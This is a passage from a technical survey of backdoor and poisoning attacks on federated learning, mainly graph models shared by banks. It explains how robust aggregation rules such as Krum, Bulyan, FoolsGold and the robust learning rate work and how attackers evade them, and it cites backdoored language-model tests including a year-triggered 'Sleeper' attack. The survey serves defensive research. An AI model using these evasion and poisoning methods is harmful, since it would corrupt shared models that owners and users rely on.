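Many of these tests give the attacker at least 20% of the clients and let it attack in every round. Critics of poisoning research have long objected to such assumptions. Sun and colleagues concluded in 2019 that an attacker must control many clients to have reasonable success. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that researchers assume far more compromised clients than a real system with millions of users would have, and concluded that federated learning is highly robust in practice, even with simple defences.

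Their conclusion doesn't directly apply to backdoors, because they mainly studied attacks meant to make a model worse overall. Such attacks have to counteract what the model learns from honest clients about ordinary inputs, whereas a backdoor for rare inputs, like those of Wang and colleagues, does not. But the objection to the number of attackers applies to both kinds of attack, since 20% of a federation of a million phones would be 200,000 compromised phones.

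### What BackFed found

Dao and colleagues designed the BackFed benchmark partly to replace unrealistic tests. Their attacker controls 10% of clients, and the server picks clients at random, so the number of malicious clients picked varies from round to round. In the image tests, the malicious clients poison 20 of every 64 training examples. The benchmark covers images and text, but not graphs.

Under plain averaging, the results depended mostly on the trigger. A fixed pattern succeeded about 60% of the time on both CIFAR-10 and handwriting. In A3FL, one malicious client optimises a small patch and shares it with the others. This attack succeeded 96.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 60.1% on handwriting. IBA, which trains a network to generate triggers, reached 100% and 97.6%. In the two text tasks, model replacement's success rate stayed above 95%, and the backdoor kept working for 200 rounds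 after the attack stopped.

Distributed triggers did much worse, succeeding 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on handwriting. Dao and colleagues attribute this to timing. In the original image attack by Xie and colleagues, all attackers took part in the same rounds, so the parts of the trigger reached the model together. Under random selection, the parts can arrive in different rounds. When Dao and colleagues restored the original conditions, the attack became stronger and lasted longer.

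This criticism applies less to banks. In a small federation, every member can take part in every round, as all clients do in the five-client tests of Xu and colleagues and in *Bkd-FedGNN*. Two colluding banks would then always act together. It is also natural to assume that they would attack in every round, whereas a compromised phone would take part only occasionally.

Dao and colleagues also found mistakes in the code of earlier attacks. Most of these attacks added the trigger after rescaling the image, although a real attacker can only change the image before the model's software processes it. A3FL's code allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and fixing this made the attack significantly less effective. Similar mistakes could happen with graphs, such as a trigger that gives an account a negative age.

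BackFed only partly answers the sceptics. It confirms that backdoors work without perfectly timed attackers, but 10% is still a large share of clients to compromise. In the handwriting test, it means 355 of the 3,550 clients. There has been little progress since Sun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues on the question of what an attacker could do with a handful of phones among millions.

### When one member is a large share

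The best reply to the sceptics is that some federations are small. Xu and colleagues defend their five-client tests by pointing out that a federation of organisations may have from two to a hundred members. One dishonest member makes up 20% of a federation of five equal members, and 7.7% of one with 13, the number of institutions in Swift's trial.

One dishonest bank among 13 members is about 8%, which falls between the 5% and 10% columns of the FedShift team's re-test. At those shares, random triggers succeeded at most 24% of the time. GTA's success rate ranged from 2% on proteins to 99% on fake news, and it reached 49% and 78% on the Ethereum data, the closest match to the bank example. A dishonest bank could also poison much more than a tenth of its graphs, since nobody else sees them, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this would help. On this evidence, one dishonest member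 out of 13 is a serious threat, though success is far from guaranteed.

A single dishonest member was also enough for the image and video attacks by Fenaux and colleagues (one of 20 clients) and Kaur and colleagues (one of four agencies).

A small federation has some advantages, because its members know each other and have contracts, and an attacker can't register a thousand fake banks. But a dishonest employee or contractor who controls a bank's training data would have the same opportunity to attack as a dishonest bank.

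### Small, tidy datasets

The assumption that 20% of clients are malicious is thus more reasonable for banks than for phones, but the test data don't look much like a bank's. Researchers usually divide one public dataset among the clients, which leaves each client with very little data. Xu and colleagues mostly used five clients for this reason, and they acknowledge the small datasets as a possible limitation. Yang and colleagues divided MUTAG, a collection of 188 molecules, among 20 clients, so each client had fewer than ten molecules.

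With so few examples, a handful of poisoned graphs can change a local model a great deal, and honest clients' updates are noisy. Such small datasets could make attacks look either stronger or weaker than they would be at a bank with a million customers. A larger honest dataset would give a better model of ordinary behaviour but wouldn't necessarily contain examples that contradict the trigger.

Dividing up a single dataset also makes the clients more alike. Xu and colleagues gave their clients different mixes of classes, but the graphs still came from one collection. They let the attacker base its trigger size on its own graphs because the average size of those graphs is close to the average for the whole dataset. A bank that serves farmers couldn't assume that its average graph size is close to that of a bank that serves importers. A trigger that stands out in the attacker's data might also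 be common at another bank, whose honest examples would then train the model to ignore it.

The Ethereum dataset is the most relevant of these collections, but half of its 5,070 graphs belong to accounts involved in phishing or hacking, a higher share than in real fraud detection. At a bank where 2% of customers are fraudsters, a malicious client would have few fraudulent graphs to relabel as "legitimate". But the model would already lean towards "legitimate", which would make the attack easier. A test with realistic proportions would show which effect is stronger.

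### Systems in use

There is little evidence about real federated graph systems. Yang and colleagues write that Alibaba and Amazon have deployed and released frameworks, or sets of tools, for building them (FederatedScope-GNN and FedML-GNN). They mention this in passing, as a reason to worry about backdoors in disease prediction, and don't say who uses the frameworks or for what. The releases show that companies are interested, but not that any group of banks or hospitals relies on a model trained with these tools.

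The trials by Swift and by Losavio and colleagues don't fill this gap either, because both used synthetic data.

None of the attack studies discussed here documents a backdoor in a deployed federated graph model. Their success rates all come from simulations in which the researchers controlled every client. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a successful backdoor leaves accuracy on clean data almost unchanged, the server never sees the poisoned data, and a bank that discovered a backdoor would have good reason to keep quiet.

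## How do robust aggregation rules decide which updates to trust?

The server can't inspect its clients' data, so it has to judge an update by the numbers in it. A robust aggregation rule replaces the plain average with a formula that limits the influence of a few malicious clients. Depending on which of the main rules it uses, the server treats an update as suspicious if it is large, far from the other updates, very similar to another update, or different in direction from the others.

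Much of the theory comes from research on "Byzantine" failures, in which some machines in a distributed system may send anything. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no average with fixed non-zero weights can tolerate even one such machine. An attacker who knows the other updates can set the result to any value by model replacement. The paper considers attackers who know every honest update and the server's rule. A gray-box attacker knows less, so a guarantee against the paper's attackers also covers gray-box attackers.

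Suppose seven banks each send the server a proposed change to a single weight. The five honest banks send 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, which average 1.04. The other two are malicious and both send 7.0. The plain average of all seven is 2.74.

### Size: clipping and noise

Norm clipping is the limit on update length described earlier: the server shortens every update longer than $M$. The server can also add random noise to the result. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, write the combined rule in a form that, with equally weighted clients, becomes

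$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\lVert\Delta_i\rVert/M)} + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2M^2)\right)$$

where $\Delta_i$ is client $i$'s update, $n$ is the number of clients, $\eta$ is the server's learning rate and $\mathcal{N}$ is Gaussian noise. With $M = 1.5$ and no noise, the server cuts each 7.0 to 1.5, and the average falls from 2.74 to 1.17.

The server could also discard any update whose norm exceeds a threshold $M$. Sun and colleagues point out that this makes no difference against an attacker who knows $M$ and keeps every update within it.

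Clipping relies on the assumption that a malicious update must be long to be effective. It guarantees that $f$ attackers contribute at most $fM/n$ to the average in one round, which is 0.43 in the example, but their contributions can add up over many rounds.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one client's participation barely changes the probability of any particular trained model. A strong guarantee would also limit what a malicious client could achieve, but it normally requires a lot of noise. Sun and colleagues add much less, which they call "weak" differential privacy. They chose the noise level and the length limit by experiment and give no rule for setting either, so their version has no formal guarantee against backdoors.

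### Distance, one weight at a time: median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median handles each weight separately. For weight $k$, the server sorts the values from all clients and takes the middle one:

$$g_k = \text{median}\{\Delta_{1,k}, \ldots, \Delta_{n,k}\}$$

In the example, the sorted values are 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 7.0 and 7.0, so the median is 1.2. Sending 7,000 instead of 7.0 would not change it.

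The trimmed mean drops a fraction $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the rest:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{x\in U_k} x$$

where $U_k$ contains the remaining values. If the server drops two values at each end, it keeps 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, which average 1.23. The rule removes both attackers' values here, but also two honest ones.

Both rules handle each weight separately, so the combined update can take its first weight from one bank and its second from another, and match no update that any bank sent.

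*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the median and the trimmed mean for clients that send one gradient per round. It assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that all honest data come from the same distribution. The trimmed mean also needs $\beta$ to be at least the malicious share $\alpha = f/n$, so the server has to know an upper limit on that share, which it doesn't need for the median.

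If each client holds $N$ examples, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of weights. The median's error has an extra term of $1/N$. The first term above is the damage from the attackers. It shrinks as clients get more data, because honest clients then agree more closely and an attacker has less room to hide between them. Yin and colleagues proved that, for well-behaved (strongly convex) losses, no algorithm can improve on this dependence on $\alpha$, $n$ and $N$.

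Banks would get much less out of these theorems than the formula suggests. A bank for farmers and a bank for importers will disagree however much data they have, so the first term would not shrink in the same way. The number of weights $d$ is another problem. The theorem for the median requires, among other things, that

$$\frac{f}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(\ldots)}{n-f}} < \frac{1}{2}$$

where the logarithm depends on the amount of data and the smoothness of the loss. In any realistic case, this means more than four honest clients for every weight in the model. Thirteen banks could not meet the condition for a model with ten weights, and even a small GNN has thousands.

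The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound is proportional to $d$. Under the weaker assumption that only the covariance of the gradients is bounded, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) gives the error of both rules as proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha d}$, while the best estimators achieve $\sqrt{\alpha}$.

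### Distance between whole updates: Krum

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates and selects one of them. Two attackers could defeat the more obvious rule of picking the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. If one sends 18.8 and the other sends 4.0, the average of all seven values is exactly 4.0. The server would then choose 4.0, because the average minimises the total squared distance.

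Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. The server assumes that there are at most $f$ attackers and gives each update a score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j\in C_i}\lVert\Delta_i - \Delta_j\rVert^2$$

where $C_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the result for the round.

With seven banks and two attackers, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. The value 0.9 has neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, so its score is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.19. The values 1.0 and 1.2 score 0.21 and 0.22. A malicious 7.0 is at distance zero from the other malicious update, but its other two neighbours are honest updates far away, so it scores about 64. Krum selects 0.9 because it has the lowest score.

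An attacker therefore can't get its update selected with the help of accomplices alone, because it has at most $f-1$ of them and some of its neighbours must be honest. If the attackers send 1.15 instead of 7.0, each malicious value has neighbours at distances of 0, 0.05 and 0.15, and its score of 0.025 is the lowest. Krum then uses 1.15 as the whole result for that round.

A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, so that the server uses the work of more than one client. The next table compares the rules in both cases, with Multi-Krum averaging the five updates with the lowest scores.

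| Rule | Both attackers send 7.0 | Both attackers send 1.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.74 | 1.07 |
| Clipping at 1.5, no noise | 1.17 | 1.07 |
| Median | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.23 | 1.10 |
| Krum | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.04 | 1.08 |

When the attackers send 7.0, Multi-Krum keeps only the five honest updates. When they send 1.15, it keeps both malicious updates and discards 0.6 and 1.5, which come from the two most unusual honest banks. All the results in the second column are close to the honest average, but in a real model the attackers' update would contain many thousands of weights, and Krum would accept all of them together.

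### What Krum guarantees

Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$ and honest gradients that are independent draws from one distribution. It also requires those gradients to be accurate. Let $g$ be the true gradient of the average loss and $D$ the typical (root-mean-square) distance of an honest gradient from $g$. The condition is

$$c\,D < \lVert g\rVert, \qquad c = \sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

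If it holds, Krum's choice points in roughly the right direction on average, at an angle of less than 90 degrees to $g$.

This condition is strict. With seven clients and two attackers, $c$ is about 7.3. The honest values in the example average 1.04 and typically lie about 0.3 from that average. If we use these as estimates of $g$ and $D$, $cD$ is about 2.2, more than twice the gradient, so the theorem doesn't cover even this simple example. With thirteen clients and one attacker, $c$ is still about 5.4.

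The condition also gets harder to meet as training goes on, because the gradient shrinks towards zero while the differences between clients remain. Blanchard and colleagues therefore guarantee only that training reaches an "almost flat" region, where $\lVert g\rVert \le cD$. They write that attackers can exploit the noise in honest gradients in that region to bias the server's choice. A model near convergence is in such a region, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted near convergence tended to last.

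*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a slight change to Krum that raises the share of malicious clients it can tolerate to just under half. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, by which they mean that it accurately estimates the average of the honest updates. They also tighten the bounds for Krum.

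### Bulyan: Krum followed by trimming

Krum's score adds up differences over all weights, so in a large model it can miss a large change to a single weight. Suppose honest updates differ by about 1 unit in each of a million weights. The distance between two of them is then roughly $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$, or 1,000 units. An attacker can copy an honest-looking update and change one weight by hundreds of units, and the result will still be no farther from the honest updates than they are from each other.

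*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) uses this kind of weakness to argue that "convergence is not enough", since training can converge to a poor model. It proposes a two-step aggregation rule called Bulyan.

1. The server runs Krum repeatedly, each time setting aside the chosen update, until it has selected $n-2f$ updates.
2. For each weight, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the $n-4f$ values closest to that median.

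The first step removes updates that are far away as a whole, and the second removes extreme values in individual weights. Together they give a stronger guarantee than convergence alone, because they also limit how far attackers can shift any single weight. This limit shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$.

In return, Bulyan tolerates fewer attackers, since it needs $n \ge 4f+3$. The table shows the largest number of attackers each limit allows, ignoring the theorems' other conditions.

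| Rule | Limit | 5 clients | 7 clients | 13 clients | 20 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | $f < n/2$ | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Krum | $2f+2 < n$ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Bulyan | $n \ge 4f+3$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Bulyan would need eleven banks to tolerate two attackers, so it cannot protect a federation of seven. The five-client federations of Xu and colleagues have two or three malicious clients, too many for either Krum or Bulyan.

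### Similarity: FoolsGold

Krum favours updates that closely resemble others, whereas FoolsGold sets a weight for each client in every round and gives less weight to clients whose updates are similar. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) presents FoolsGold as a defence against an attacker who joins a federation under many false identities, called sybils. It assumes that clients with a common malicious goal will send more similar updates than honest clients, whose data differ.

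1. The server adds up each client's updates from all rounds so far. Single updates vary a lot by chance, but the sum shows where the client is pushing the model.
2. It computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between the sums of every pair of clients, concentrating on the features that matter most to the model's output. Let $v_i$ be client $i$'s highest similarity to any other client.
3. It "pardons" clients that resemble a more suspicious one. If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$.
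4. It sets $a_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$ and divides all these values by the largest.
5. It pushes the values towards 0 or 1 with $a_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i} + 0.5\right)$, where $\kappa$ is a setting, and cuts off anything outside that range. The new global model is $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_i a_i\Delta_i$.

Suppose two colluding banks have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest bank has a similarity of 0.5 to one of them and less to everyone else. Pardoning lowers the 0.5 to 0.26. The colluders each get a weight of $1 - 0.95 = 0.05$, and the honest bank gets 0.74. If 0.74 is the largest weight, rescaling changes the weights to 0.07 and 1, and the last step, with $\kappa = 1$, changes them to 0 and 1. The server then ignores the colluders' updates and uses the honest bank's update in full.

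FoolsGold compares the directions of updates because an attacker can change an update's length freely, but changing its direction weakens the attack. It can't be applied to the seven single-number updates, which all point the same way. The server doesn't need to estimate the number of attackers, but it must see individual updates, so it can't use secure aggregation. Each class must also appear in at least one honest client's data.

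FoolsGold looks for malicious updates that resemble each other, so it can miss a lone attacker. Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a rule that handles a limited number of attackers. The similarity assumption may also fit graphs poorly. Xu and colleagues suggest that different partial triggers change a graph's structure in different ways, so the malicious updates may not be similar.

Under FoolsGold's convergence theorem, if the weights assigned to attackers go to 0 and those assigned to honest clients go to 1, training converges as it would on the honest clients' data alone. That would be excellent protection against a backdoor, but the result depends on the assumption that attackers' accumulated updates become very similar while honest ones stay sufficiently different.

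### Disagreement: robust learning rate

The robust learning rate (RLR) of Ozdayi and colleagues takes a vote on every weight. Each client votes by the sign of its proposed change, up or down. If the margin of the vote reaches a threshold $\theta$, the server makes its usual step. If not, it reverses the step:

$$\eta_k = \begin{cases}\eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_i \text{sgn}(\Delta_{i,k})\right| \ge \theta\\ -\eta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

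The server multiplies the averaged change to weight $k$ by $\eta_k$. Ozdayi and colleagues conjecture that a backdoor needs some weights to move in directions that honest training doesn't support. Reversing the step on those weights should push the model away from the backdoor, while skipping it would leave the weights unchanged.

Suppose two of seven banks are attackers and $\theta = 3$. If both attackers and two honest banks vote up while the other three honest banks vote down, the margin is 1 and the server reverses the step. If all five honest banks vote up and both attackers vote down, the margin is 3 and the step goes ahead. But if one honest bank also votes down, the margin falls to 1, and the server reverses a step that four of the five honest banks voted for.

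The vote uses only the signs of the updates, but the step also depends on their size. If the honest banks send their usual values and both attackers send −7.0, the vote passes with a margin of 3, but the average is −1.26 and the weight moves down. Clipping the updates at 1.5 would make the average +0.31. RLR works with any aggregation rule, and Ozdayi and colleagues note that the server can easily combine it with clipping and noise.

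RLR assumes that the number of attackers is well below $\theta$. Its convergence theorem requires the vote on each weight to have less than a 0.25 probability of failing. The average squared gradient then falls towards a bound that doesn't shrink to zero, however long training continues. Triggers don't appear in the theorem's conditions or conclusion, so the claim that RLR removes backdoors depends on the conjecture and on experiments.

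### Why convergence doesn't rule out a backdoor

The classical theorems for the median, the trimmed mean and Krum are about the average loss on ordinary data,

$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(w; z)]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of honest examples. When $F$ is strongly convex, with a single lowest point $w^*$, Yin and colleagues prove that training ends close to $w^*$. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex. For such losses they prove only that training at some point reaches weights where the gradient of $F$ is small, much like the "almost flat" region of Blanchard and colleagues. Under the theorems' conditions, then, attackers can't stop the model from learning its ordinary task about as well as it would without them.

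A backdoor attacker doesn't want to stop convergence. Suppose one customer in a million has a transaction graph that contains the trigger. A model that misclassifies all of these customers has an error rate at most one millionth higher than an otherwise identical model that classifies them correctly. $F$ is nearly the same for both models, so a proof that $F$ is nearly as low as possible doesn't show which one training produced. Ozdayi and colleagues similarly note that these rules were developed mainly to stop attacks on convergence.

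A guarantee that the trained weights end up within some distance of $w^*$ would be more useful, because it would rule out a backdoor if every backdoored model were farther away than that. The theorems don't establish how far away backdoored models are, and Wang and colleagues' result on small weight changes suggests that they can be very close.

A stricter rule can't block every backdoored update. Fenaux and colleagues argue that any rule of this kind must accept some updates for the model to learn. Each such rule will therefore also accept a backdoored update that is close enough to the honest ones.

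## Why do these rules only partly stop backdoors in graph models?

Researchers have tested FoolsGold, Krum, Bulyan and the robust learning rate (RLR) on federated graph models, and each has let some backdoors through. This is partly because a malicious client keeps some influence under any limit, and because honest updates differ enough that a malicious one can go unnoticed. Attackers who use different triggers may also send updates that don't resemble each other, and small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in behaviour. Some federations also encrypt individual updates, which prevents the server from inspecting them.

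### Limited influence adds up

Clipping limits what a malicious client can add in one round, but a backdoor can build up over many rounds. Suppose ten banks share a model and the server clips every update at a length of 0.5. The backdoor works once the attacker has shifted the model by 0.6, and in each round honest training removes 10% of the shift that is already there. One malicious bank adds 0.5/10 = 0.05 per round, so the shift $s$ develops as

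$$s_{t+1} = 0.9\,s_t + 0.05$$

The shift levels off at 0.5, where honest training removes as much as the attacker adds each round, so the backdoor never works. Two malicious banks add 0.1 per round. Their shift would level off at 1.0, and the backdoor starts working when the shift passes 0.6 in the ninth round.

In general, the shift levels off at

$$\frac{fM}{nr}$$

where $f$ is the number of attackers, $M$ is the clipping length, $n$ is the number of clients and $r$ is the share of the shift that honest training removes per round. The server chooses $M$ and knows $n$, but it doesn't know $f$ or $r$. If $r$ were below 8.3% instead of 10%, a single malicious bank would succeed, and $r$ can be close to zero if no honest bank has customers whose graphs resemble the trigger. The server could halve $M$, which would stop both attackers in the example, but this would also shorten many honest updates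 and slow down learning.

In image tests by Dao and colleagues, a length limit stopped the one-round attack but not the slow one, which fits this account. None of the graph tests below uses clipping alone, so the evidence for this point comes from other kinds of models.

Adding noise has a similar problem. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, tested it on large language models that ten clients fine-tuned together, with up to four of the clients malicious. Noise strong enough for a formal privacy guarantee cut the success rate of five backdoor attacks to 0%, but the model then wrote nonsense. The attacks succeeded 47–87% of the time against the milder noise from FLAME, used without the clustering and clipping of updates that FLAME normally includes.

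### Honest clients disagree too

A rule that rejects unusual updates works best if honest updates are alike. Chen and colleagues measured how much this similarity matters for their own defence, also called FedGraph. The shared model is a language model, and the "graph" in the defence's name is a graph of clients. The server links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8. It then describes each client by its position in this graph, such as by its number of links, and excludes clients whose position is unusual.

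The next table shows averages over five attacks as the clients' data became more alike. The second column gives the attack success rate under plain averaging, and the last two show how well FedGraph identified the malicious clients.

| Clients' data | Success without defence | Malicious clients detected | Honest clients wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different | 55.9% | 85.3% | 5.0% |
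| Different | 61.8% | 93.6% | 2.8% |
| Similar | 67.7% | 98.3% | 1.0% |
| Very similar | 72.9% | 98.3% | 0.7% |
| IID | 66.2% | 91.8% | 3.0% |

As expected, FedGraph was worst at detecting malicious clients when data differed most between clients. For one attack in that setting, it found only 56% of the malicious clients and wrongly excluded 15% of the honest ones. Even so, it kept the average attack success rate below 3% in every setting. Chen and colleagues also write that backdoors are more effective when clients' data differ (non-IID data), but in their results, when no defence was used, the attacks were least successful where the data differed most.

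Graph models show the same pattern. *FedLSG* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on node classification with IID and non-IID data in four tests. Without a defence, the attacks' success rate was 1 to 7 percentage points higher on IID data in every test. Zhou and colleagues think that poisoned updates influence clients more easily when their data are similar. Their defence did much better on IID data in one test and somewhat worse in another. Varied data therefore make a malicious update harder to find, but also seem to weaken the attack a little.

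Disagreement among honest clients is a bigger problem for RLR, which reverses the step on any weight where the clients' vote is too close. In their extended study, Xu and colleagues tested RLR on graph classification with five clients, two of them malicious in the distributed attack and one in the centralised attack. On the protein data, RLR made both attacks much less successful against all three GNNs, with drops of up to 60%. On NCI1, it cut the centralised attack's success rate against GCN from around 100% to 20%, but the attacks were more successful against GAT and GraphSAGE than they were without RLR. The attacks were also more successful with RLR on TRIANGLES.

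We can learn little about backdoors from these changes, because RLR ruined the models. Clean accuracy fell to around 50% on both NCI1 and the protein data. Always choosing the larger class would give about 60% on the protein data. If a model is guessing, its attack success rate mostly reflects which class it predicts more often.

The vote itself could have caused this damage. The winning margin has to reach a threshold that is higher than the number of attackers. With two attackers among five clients, the threshold must be at least 3, so at least four clients have to agree. If both attackers vote against three unanimous honest clients, the server reverses the honest step. Even without attackers, if five clients voted at random on a weight, the server would reverse the step 62.5% of the time. Xu and colleagues similarly suspect that RLR treated honest updates as malicious. They add that the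 number of attackers in their tests can exceed the threshold, which breaks RLR's main assumption.

### Where the robust learning rate helped

RLR did much better in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, which had 20 clients and ran for 200 rounds. The tests used two small citation networks (Citeseer and PubMed), a large one (Ogb-arxiv) and a network of photographs (Flickr). The table gives the success rates of UGBA and DPGBA, the two attacks designed to attach inconspicuous triggers to nodes.

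| Dataset | UGBA, no defence | UGBA, RLR | DPGBA, no defence | DPGBA, RLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 99.7% | 97.6% | 92.4% | 63.0% |
| PubMed | 94.2% | 78.8% | 93.5% | 40.5% |
| Flickr | 83.3% | 78.6% | 87.2% | 36.6% |
| Ogb-arxiv | 99.5% | 1.8% | 95.4% | 42.3% |

RLR also cut the success rate of SBA's random triggers from 48% to 15% on Citeseer and from 51% to 21% on PubMed. On the other two datasets, SBA failed even without a defence. RLR therefore weakened every attack that had worked, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 2.5 percentage points. This is the best result of the four rules on graph models.

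However, the benefit was very uneven. RLR almost eliminated UGBA on Ogb-arxiv but hardly affected it on Citeseer. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the difference. Two unrelated defences, which add noise to the graph or drop edges at random, also cut UGBA's success rate on Ogb-arxiv to below 8%, so the backdoor there may have been easy to disrupt by almost any means, not just RLR.

These tests were also unusually hard for RLR. Zhou and colleagues made 12 of the 20 clients (60%) malicious. A threshold above 12 would require at least 17 clients to agree, so the eight honest clients could never outvote the attackers. No theorem guaranteed protection under these conditions, but RLR still helped. A test with one or two attackers among 20 clients would be more informative for banks because it would show whether RLR works reliably when its main assumption holds.

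### Attackers need not look alike

A distributed attack can break FoolsGold's assumption that malicious updates resemble each other, because each malicious client trains on its own trigger. Xu and colleagues tested FoolsGold on graph classification with five clients, and it stopped neither of their attacks. On NCI1 and the protein data, success rates were slightly higher with the defence than without it, and clean accuracy was about the same. On TRIANGLES, the distributed attack's success rate didn't change for GraphSAGE, but for GAT it rose and clean accuracy fell.

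In the distributed attack on GraphSAGE, FoolsGold slightly increased the attackers' influence. It gave both attackers the full weight of 1.00 and the three honest clients weights of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.78. The attackers therefore had 45% of the total weight, compared with 40% under a plain average.

The result was much worse with a lone attacker. The server gave the attacker a weight of 1.00 and each of the four honest clients 0.00, so it built the global model entirely from malicious updates. For GraphSAGE, the attack's success rate rose by about 20% and clean accuracy fell by more than 20%.

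FoolsGold's formula produces this outcome in a simple example. Suppose four honest banks have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the attacker has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The honest banks start with a weight of $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ and the attacker with about 0.96. After rescaling, the last step sets any value below about 0.38 to zero (if $\kappa = 1$), so the honest banks lose all their weight because they are so similar to one another.

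Fung and colleagues had warned that FoolsGold could miss a lone attacker, but in this test it also reduced the weight given to honest clients. The clients all held parts of the same dataset, which probably made the honest updates more alike than those of real banks would be. Banks with very different customers might keep more of their weight.

The weights confirm that the malicious updates in the distributed attack didn't stand out as similar, but they don't prove Xu and colleagues' explanation, which is that the attackers used different triggers. One could test this explanation directly by checking whether FoolsGold catches two attackers that share a trigger.

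The language-model tests by Chen and colleagues offer an indirect comparison. The malicious clients all used the same trigger, or the same small set of triggers, and aimed for the same output. Their updates were very similar. In two examples with four attackers, each attacker was linked to the other three and to no honest clients. FedGraph detected 95.5% of malicious clients and wrongly excluded only 2.3% of honest ones. This fits the idea that attackers with a common trigger are easier to detect, although the models and training method also differed from those of Xu and colleagues.

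FedGraph was also much worse at finding a lone attacker, detecting it only 30–40% of the time. In one of the two examples, the honest clients had no links to anyone. A lone attacker would have none either, so the server could not tell it from the honest clients.

The attack was usually weak in this case as well. With one malicious client out of ten and no defence, the average success rate was about 10%, but three of the five attacks failed completely and one succeeded 37% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that attackers have to choose between being effective and staying hidden. That is broadly right, but Sleeper, an attack triggered by a mention of the year 2024, was an exception when there were three malicious clients. FedGraph detected only 17% of the malicious clients, and the attack succeeded 34% of the time, slightly more than without a defence.

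Both similarity checks are weakest against a single dishonest member, which is also the most likely case in a federation of 13 banks. The trade-off that Chen and colleagues describe may not protect a graph model, since a lone attacker in Xu and colleagues' tests could succeed around 100% of the time on NCI1. However, that attacker was one of only five clients and used a large trigger.

Xu and colleagues first reported that FLAME also failed against their attacks, but later withdrew the claim because of a mistake in their implementation. The FLAME results in their extended study may have the same problem, so neither study is reliable evidence that FLAME fails on graph models.

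### Small changes to many weights

Krum and Bulyan measure the distance between updates, but in a large model, distance poorly predicts how an update will affect the model's behaviour. Suppose a model has 10,000 weights and each honest update differs from the average by about 1 unit in every weight, up or down at random. Each honest update is about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ units from the average. An attacker starts from the average and shifts every weight by only 0.3, always in the direction that strengthens the backdoor. The malicious update is only 30 units from the average, so Krum would select it over any honest one.

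Suppose that the model's response to the trigger changes by 1 unit for every unit of shift in the attacker's direction. The attacker's changes all push the same way, so they add up to $0.3 \times 10{,}000 = 3{,}000$. The random differences in an honest update mostly cancel out and change the response by only about 100. The malicious update therefore has about thirty times the effect on the backdoor, even though it is much closer to the average than an honest update is.

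*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack in which colluding clients estimate from their own data how much honest updates vary, then shift each weight by an amount within that range. The attack got past Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, and it could plant backdoors as well as reduce accuracy. Fang and colleagues (2020) designed attacks for specific rules, including Krum and the median, but only to make the model worse overall.

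Chen and colleagues also name the number of weights as a difficulty, since even the small part of the language model that their clients trained had nearly 17 million. When the updates were compressed to fewer dimensions before clustering, the five attacks still succeeded 25–78% of the time.

### Krum and Bulyan on graph models

Liu and colleagues, who developed FedShift, tested FoolsGold, Krum and Bulyan on six graph classification datasets. A tenth of the clients were malicious and poisoned a fifth of their graphs. In most tests, this meant 4 of 40 clients, few enough for both Krum and Bulyan. But with a defence in place, Liu and colleagues report only a combined score,

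$$S = A\,C^{A}$$

where $A$ is the attack success rate and $C$ is the clean accuracy. They give the two rates separately only for tests without a defence.

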